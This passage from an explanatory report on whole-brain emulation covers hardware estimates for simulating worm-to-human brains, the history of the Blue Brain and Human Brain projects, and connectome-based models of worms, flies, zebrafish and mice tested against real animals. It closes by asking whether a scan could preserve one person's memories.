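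These delays are likely to get worse as chips improve. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the speed of the links between chips. At those rates, over twenty years processing speed grows 59,000-fold, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link speed 29-fold.

However slowly a simulation runs, the memory it needs sets a minimum size for the machine. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes of memory. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues cut memory use by 78%, partly by regenerating synapses when needed, as Izhikevich had, instead of storing them. Their program uses a repeatable random-number formula, so it regenerates the same synapses every time.

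### From a worm to a human

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the hardware needed for four species by counting the operations in each model's equations. Their simple scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The moderately complex one uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They left out larval zebrafish because they found no reliable synapse count.

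Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give figures for the mouse and human in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the work. The worm and fly figures in the table are scaled from the mouse figures by number of synapses, assuming the mouse has 2.2 × 10^11. The GPU counts for the mouse and human come from Schons and assume the simplest kind of neuron.

| Animal | Neurons | Memory | FLOP/s | GPUs |
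|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | under 0.1 megabytes | 1 to 3 × 10^8 | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 gigabytes | 1 to 2 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 to 2 terabytes | 5 to 10 × 10^15 | about 20 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | 10^19 | about 20,000 |

The mouse figures are based on two to five FLOPs per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation by a few powers of ten. That would bring the human total much closer to Carlsmith's range.

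The simulation needs more chips for memory than for arithmetic. At the 16-bit precision these estimates assume, 2,500 NVIDIA Rubin processors could supply 10^19 FLOP/s, but holding the model in memory would take between 3,500 and 10,400.

Even 20,000 Rubin processors could not run such a model in real time if the program had to read all the model's data at every step. With 1,000 terabytes of data and 10,000 steps per simulated second, running in real time would require reading 10^19 bytes per second. The processors together could read 3.8 × 10^17 bytes per second, so the simulation would run at least 26 times slower than real time. With 3,000 terabytes, it would run at least 78 times slower. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would largely solve this problem, but the program would still have to handle scattered memory accesses and small messages, as CerebroSim does.

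Both scenarios leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the resulting models could not form new memories.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram's Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the project used an IBM Blue Gene computer to simulate a column of rat cortex down to the ion channels. In 2009, Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The project's best-known result, in 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has more than a million times as many neurons. Blue Brain ended in 2024.

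The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 with funding from the European Union. Its planned budget was about €1 billion, but it received about €600 million. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow focus. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities. For whole brains, it relied mainly on The Virtual Brain, a program that simulates the average activity of groups of neurons.

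The project never produced a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a human brain, but some of its software has been useful. The physicist Markus Diesmann, quoted in EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, credits the project with supporting NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking networks. Golosio and colleagues ran their macaque model on a GPU version of NEST.

The failure to simulate a human brain by 2019 is only weak evidence that the computing estimates were wrong. By 2022, Fudan's team had enough hardware for 86 billion simple neurons, but nobody had the data to set those neurons up like a real brain, and nobody has it yet. Schons calls this lack of data the central challenge, even for worms and flies, whose brains take little computing power to simulate.

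### Random wiring and guessed parameters

Nobody has mapped the individual synapses of a whole mouse or human brain, so most of the synapses in these simulations are made up. Feng and colleagues started from MRI scans, which divide the brain into small blocks. In their model, each block of cortex contains about 870,000 neurons. They used the scans to estimate how strongly one block connects to another, but their program generates the individual connections, and their strengths and delays, at random.

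This also means the model needs less memory than a simulation of a real brain's wiring would. CerebroSim can regenerate its synapses from a formula only because the program generated them and they never change. The synapses in a scan of Ruth's brain would follow no such formula, so the computer would have to store them, along with every change as she learned.

Modellers often have to guess the strengths of connections and then adjust them until the activity looks right. *Multi scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) describes a model with 3.47 million neurons. When connections within and between areas had the same strength, the model's activity didn't match recordings from people. After the modellers strengthened the connections between areas, it reproduced spiking statistics from one part of the human frontal cortex. But other adjustments might have worked equally well,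 as they did for the lobster's stomach rhythm.

The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has more realistic cells, based on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The databases combine measurements from many animals, so the model doesn't represent any particular mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, called it "a technical milestone" that gives confidence in building much larger ones. In 2026, the Allen Institute reported that scientists think emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. It would need something like an entire data centre, and even then researchers would have to infer what some of the neurons do.

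The Digital Brain comes closest to representing one person, because its wiring is based on an MRI scan of one of its authors. But the scan is far too coarse to show single cells, and the model has only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain. A model of Ruth made the same way would have roughly the right large-scale connections, but the individual synapses, which probably hold most of her memories, would be random.

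## Testing whether a simulated nervous system behaves like the original

The largest brain simulations have mostly made-up wiring, so nobody can check their behaviour against a particular brain. Researchers can make that check with worms and fruit flies, because they have mapped the animals' synapses and can record and disturb neurons in living ones. An ordinary computer can run these models, so if a simulated worm doesn't behave like a real one, the cause isn't a lack of computing power.

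### Removing detail until behaviour changes

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a way to find out which biological details behaviour depends on. Researchers would simulate the same system at several levels of detail and see where the results begin to differ. Ideally, they would start with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simplify it until its behaviour noticeably changed. Whatever they had removed before that point would be unnecessary, at least for that behaviour. A full test would go roughly like this:

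1. Measure the animal's behaviour and neural activity, both in normal conditions and under disturbance, such as heat, a drug or the silencing of particular neurons.
2. Use part of these data to set the unknown values in the detailed model.
3. Remove one kind of detail, such as the shape of the neurons, and adjust the remaining values again.
4. Compare both models with the rest of the data, and ignore differences smaller than those between one animal and another.

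After a part is removed from a model, the remaining parameter values need to be readjusted because they can often make up for the missing part. Without this readjustment, almost any removal would look harmful. But a readjusted model may still fail when disturbed, as some models of the crab's stomach circuit did when the temperature changed.

The detailed model used as the reference has more unknown values than a simpler one. If some of those values are wrong, a simpler model that disagrees with the reference model could be closer to the animal. Researchers therefore have to test the reference model against the animal before they use it to judge other models.

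In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate straight away. They expected computing power and funding for large scanning facilities to be the main limits on larger simulations.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its connectome, which has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Forty years later, no model reproduces all of the worm's behaviours, which include crawling, reversing, searching for food, sleeping, and learning to avoid smells it has met together with something harmful.

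OpenWorm, an open-science project started in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels to its crawling body. The connectome supplied the connections between neurons, but researchers had recorded the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to infer others from related channels in other species. The simulated neurons can drive basic crawling. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm senses nothing and can't follow a scent or learn to avoid one.

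Zhao and colleagues simulated this loop in 2024 with a model called BAAIWorm. It has 136 compartment-model neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, and each movement changes what it senses next. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings from real worms, so the resemblance shows that the model can fit existing data but doesn't test whether it can predict new data.

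Removing the neurons' branches, or their synapses and gap junctions, also impaired the simulated worm's forward movement, which shows that this model relies on them. To show that crawling requires branched neurons, someone would have to remove the branches, readjust the rest of the model and find that the simulated worm still couldn't crawl.

### Where the worm's signals go

A connectome shows where signals could travel, but measured signals follow those routes only loosely. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, covering about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. Activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of the tested pairs.

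Many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no such effect. That alone doesn't contradict the connectome, because a synapse may be weak, and signals also arrive through other neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts from the connectome and estimating from gene activity which synapses excite and which inhibit. When they compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

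They then fitted the strength and sign of every wired connection to the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

One reason is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better. The neuron RID activates three types of cell to which it has no direct synapses, and these responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these chemicals, and some such signals took less than a second.

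The experiment has weaknesses too. The worms were immobilised, and even before that, the genes added to make their neurons controllable by light had slowed their crawling to about a fifth of normal speed or less. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. But the measured signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so they probably reflect how the worm's nervous system normally works.

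The atlas also gives modellers a stricter test than whether a simulated worm crawls. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those in the atlas.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

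The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet a much simpler kind of model works well for some of its behaviour. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons, connected according to a map of one female fly's brain. They took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work and used each neuron's likely neurotransmitter to estimate whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one value, the strength per synapse, which was the same throughout the model.

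They set this value so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (proboscis). The response depends on the fly's actual connections. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of the simulations that used the real wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies, in which they used light to activate or silence chosen types of neuron.

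| Prediction | Cell types | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The cells respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating the cells extends the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activating the cells doesn't extend it | 95 | 91 |
| Silencing the cells weakens the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing the cells doesn't weaken it | 5 | 4 |

Of the fly model's 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because most cell types have no effect on the proboscis. In the activation tests, only 14 of the 106 cell types extended it, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The fly model was right 95% of the time and correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that extended the proboscis. Excluding the activation tests, 84% of its predictions were right.

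Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to salt. It also predicted that these neurons could stop a fly from responding to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could block both responses. Experiments confirmed these predictions. The model also identified the main neurons of a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. One group of touch-sensitive neurons connects to a cell in that circuit through 103 synapses, and another group connects to the same cell through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly.

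Some of the model's errors may come from biological details it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself does nothing. In a real brain, it can quieten a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third cell from inhibition. This may be why the model failed to predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom. Its prediction for Usnea, a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, was also wrong. Shiu and colleagues found that blocking neuropeptide processing in Usnea had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

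The model leaves out gap junctions, neuromodulation, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger. *Connectomes* calls a simulation of this kind a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain, because its makers have to assume how the neurons behave and what state they are in. The feeding tests also exercised only a small part of the model. Even strong activation of the sugar neurons made just 455 cells fire, or 0.4% of the total, and nobody has tested most of the others in the same way.

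### Which details motion vision needed

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model has less information about the wiring, which Shiu and colleagues did not. The study simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The simulated neurons don't spike, and neither do many of the real neurons in this part of the fly. The connectome fixed which neurons connect to each other, leaving 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each cell type responds.

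Lappalainen and colleagues set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips, which they assumed was one of the circuit's jobs. They used no recordings of neural activity to do this. They then compared the activity of the network's neurons with findings from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Taken together, the ten models that did best at the task correctly predicted whether each of 32 well-studied cell types prefers light or dark. They also identified the cells known to respond to motion in one direction.

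The researchers then withheld information and trained new models, which is close to the procedure that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether a cell detects direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, no training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Training, signs and connections, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
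| Training, but only connections between cell types | Poor | Poor | Poor |

How much detail a model needs therefore depends on what it has to reproduce, even within one circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues could merge four closely related types of motion-detecting cell without harming their model's predictions. When they treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, the predictions became about as poor as those of an untrained model.

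The model covers only one function of the visual system, motion detection. It leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and its wiring repeats one local pattern across the whole eye. These simplifications are acceptable for predicting the responses in those 26 studies, but the results don't show that the fly could do without the missing parts.

### Why the same wiring allows different activity

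Suppose neurons A and B receive the same input, each makes ten synapses onto neuron C, and C must receive 200 signals a second for the circuit to work. A could fire 20 times a second while B stays silent, the reverse could happen, or each could fire 10 times a second. Which of these happens depends on how easily A and B fire, which the connectome doesn't show. All three versions have the same wiring and give C the same input, but silencing A would have a different effect in each.

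Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the fly model with identical wiring. In some, a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies did so correctly. In others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The groups did almost equally well at the task, with average errors of 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36. The correct group had the smallest error, so a low error is weak evidence that a model's cells respond as they do in the real fly.

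Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in general in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built artificial "teacher" networks, then gave "student" networks the same connections but not the same individual neuron properties. Students that learned the teacher's task often did it with different internal activity. But if a student also had to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matched the teacher's too. In the example with A, B and C, recording A is enough to work out what B is doing.

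Similarly, the fly models with the wrong direction preference also had the wrong light or dark preference in two types of cell that feed into the motion detectors. Measuring one cell type could therefore correct the models of two others.

Sparse wiring also makes a simulation more likely to match the original, because it leaves fewer ways to do the same job. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They rebuilt each network knowing only which neurons were connected, then compared the activity of individual neurons with the original. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had a rough measure of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. In the fly's brain, only about 0.01% of neuron pairs have a synapse between them.

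These results are encouraging for brain simulation, but they depend on the map including every important connection. For example, if a worm model has no path from the neuron RID to the cells it activates, a few recordings won't be enough to correct it.

### The claim of an embodied fly

In 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, presented a simulated fly whose body responds to signals from a connectome-based brain model, and promoted it as an embodied brain emulation. Giving the model a body is an advance because Shiu and colleagues had tested it only by activating some neurons and recording the activity of others. In a body, each movement changes what the fly senses, so errors can build up as they would in life.

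Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is right. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly body with 67 segments and trained artificial neural networks to control it by imitating real flies. It walks, makes rapid turns in flight and keeps its height over uneven ground without a model of the fly's brain. NeuroMechFly, another simulated fly body, learned to walk and to follow a scent around obstacles using fairly simple controllers.

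The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used needs help of this kind because it covers only the brain. It leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 33,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings. If a separate controller produces the steps, the brain model determines only when the fly walks or turns, and the demonstration can test only that. The 91% accuracy comes from experiments on the brain model alone, so it doesn't apply to the embodied fly.

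The demonstration is best seen as a simulation that uses a real connectome for part of its control. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rated published brain models on ten features and found that none scored highly on all ten. For example, the fly model has no learning or neuromodulation, so unlike a real fly, it can't remember being rejected in courtship. A newer map covers about 166,000 neurons across a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It should allow modellers to replace the separate controller with the fly's own wiring. They could then silence the same neurons in real and simulated flies and compare how they walk.

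### Predicting activity in fish and mice

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film nearly their whole brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. The fish's head was fixed while it watched nine kinds of moving pattern or changing light. Models are given part of the recording and have to predict the neural activity that follows. The benchmark leaves one of the nine conditions out of the training data to test whether a model can predict activity under conditions it wasn't trained on.

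Immer and colleagues trained an artificial network on the raw video of a fish's brain activity instead of on the activity of separate neurons. The network did better than the alternatives when it was given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as well as them when it was given a longer one. In the unfamiliar condition, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it on two other fish first didn't help.

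The benchmark measures only part of what an emulation needs. The recording captures about one frame a second, so it can't show individual spikes. The model receives no information about what the fish sees and doesn't control a tail. The researchers are also mapping the synapses of the same fish. That map should show whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

One study suggests that a model built from a wiring diagram can predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish to model the circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. They used very simple neurons, whose output is proportional to their input, and estimated each connection's strength from its synapse count. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

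The MICrONS project recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and then mapped its roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. As part of the project, Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on the responses of mouse neurons to natural films (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). The network could also predict responses to kinds of image that weren't in its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

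That is a harder test than predicting more of the same film, but the network doesn't use the mouse's wiring, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. Researchers can use it in place of the recorded neurons to try out new pictures, but its design doesn't ensure that removing one of its parts would have the same effect as removing a neuron. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* mentions other networks that start from wiring measured in the project. They do better than unconstrained networks at decision-making tasks, but that doesn't show that they do the tasks the way a mouse does.

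A model trained on an animal's behaviour can still predict its neural activity poorly. Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one at a time, in courting male flies. They trained a model on the flies' behaviour, switching off the matching part of the model each time. Even with this training, the model's predictions of neural activity correlated only at about 0.35 with recordings from real flies.

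### Missing biology or missing measurements

No model behaves like a whole worm or fly. The models may leave out biological processes that behaviour needs, or they may include the right processes but use the wrong values because nobody has measured the true ones.

Randi and colleagues provide the best evidence that models built only from wiring leave out relevant biology. Even with the most favourable connection strengths and signs, a model limited to the worm's wired connections fitted the measured signals poorly, partly because some signals are carried by chemicals that bypass synapses. The fly model's error with Usnea also suggests missing biology.

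Zanichelli and colleagues regard a lack of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. Very few datasets combine the wiring and activity of the same animal, and the wiring maps usually lack the molecular information that would help determine how strong each synapse is. Recording activity isn't enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers also have to disturb neurons and see what changes. Even in the worm, according to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons when the animal is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Its head swings too fast, and its body bends into too many shapes, for current software to track every cell.

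More data seems to improve predictions of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Each doubling of the data divided the error of one type of network by about 1.57. If this trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 8,400 worms, though that is a long extrapolation. These networks can learn any regular pattern in the data, whatever its biological cause, so their progress doesn't show that a model built from wiring would improve in the same way.

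A better test would keep the biological processes in a model the same while adding more data. If the model's errors levelled off well above the normal variation between animals, it would have to be missing a process, but if they kept falling, it would mainly need better parameter values. Nobody has done this for a whole nervous system.

The two explanations overlap. Modellers leave out neuropeptide signals partly because they don't know which cells respond to them or how strongly. Adding these signals to a worm model would take very little computation, since even directly linking every pair of neurons in the head would require only about 35,000 links. Missing measurements therefore seem to be the larger obstacle for these small animals, though some of the missing measurements are of processes that most models omit.

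Disturbing neurons systematically could supply many of them. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. A fly has about 2 × 10^10 ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring to choose which pairs to test, since neurons without a synapse between them probably have little direct effect on each other. That would leave about two million pairs. But the worm's wireless signals pass between neurons that have no synapse connecting them, so an experiment that tested only wired pairs could miss these signals.

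Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with detailed models of worms, fish and flies. Researchers would record and disturb an animal's neurons, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. They could build a model that includes all of this detail, then remove details to see which ones matter. They could also learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, which will be essential for brains too large to record.

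### What carries over to Ruth

Schons estimates that measuring every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion values a second. The best current imaging records about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which produces nearly a million times fewer values. Mapping the brain's structure has fewer physical limits, because the tissue is dead and researchers can take as long as they need. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. A model of a particular person's brain would therefore probably depend on a detailed scan and rules for inferring what each neuron does from how it looks.

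Animal experiments could supply some of these rules. If a certain kind of synapse has a predictable strength in flies, fish and mice, its strength may be predictable in people too. The worm is a less reliable guide, since many of its neurons don't spike and its small body may make chemical signals between distant cells unusually effective.

The tests so far also provide little evidence that a simulation can reproduce what is particular to an individual. Shiu and colleagues used one fly's wiring to predict what other flies would do, and Vishwanathan and colleagues did the same with fish. This works because the circuits for feeding or holding the eyes still are similar across a species. Ruth's memories depend on how her brain differs from other people's, so a model of it could pass every test of this kind without reproducing her memory of her bus route.

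Researchers could test this directly in flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, that persist for days. Researchers could measure a fly's habits, scan its brain and check whether a model built from the scan turns the same way. They could also teach some flies to avoid a smell and check whether models of those flies avoid it too. If the models failed, the same kind of scan would probably not preserve Ruth's memories.

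Nobody could silence Ruth's neurons one by one to see what changes, so her family could instead ask the emulation about events she remembers but never wrote down. A language model trained on someone's diary, like the one Zanichelli and colleagues describe, would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation should either remember the event or admit that it doesn't. The family would have to choose the questions and record Ruth's answers before the scan, and keep them from the people who build the model.
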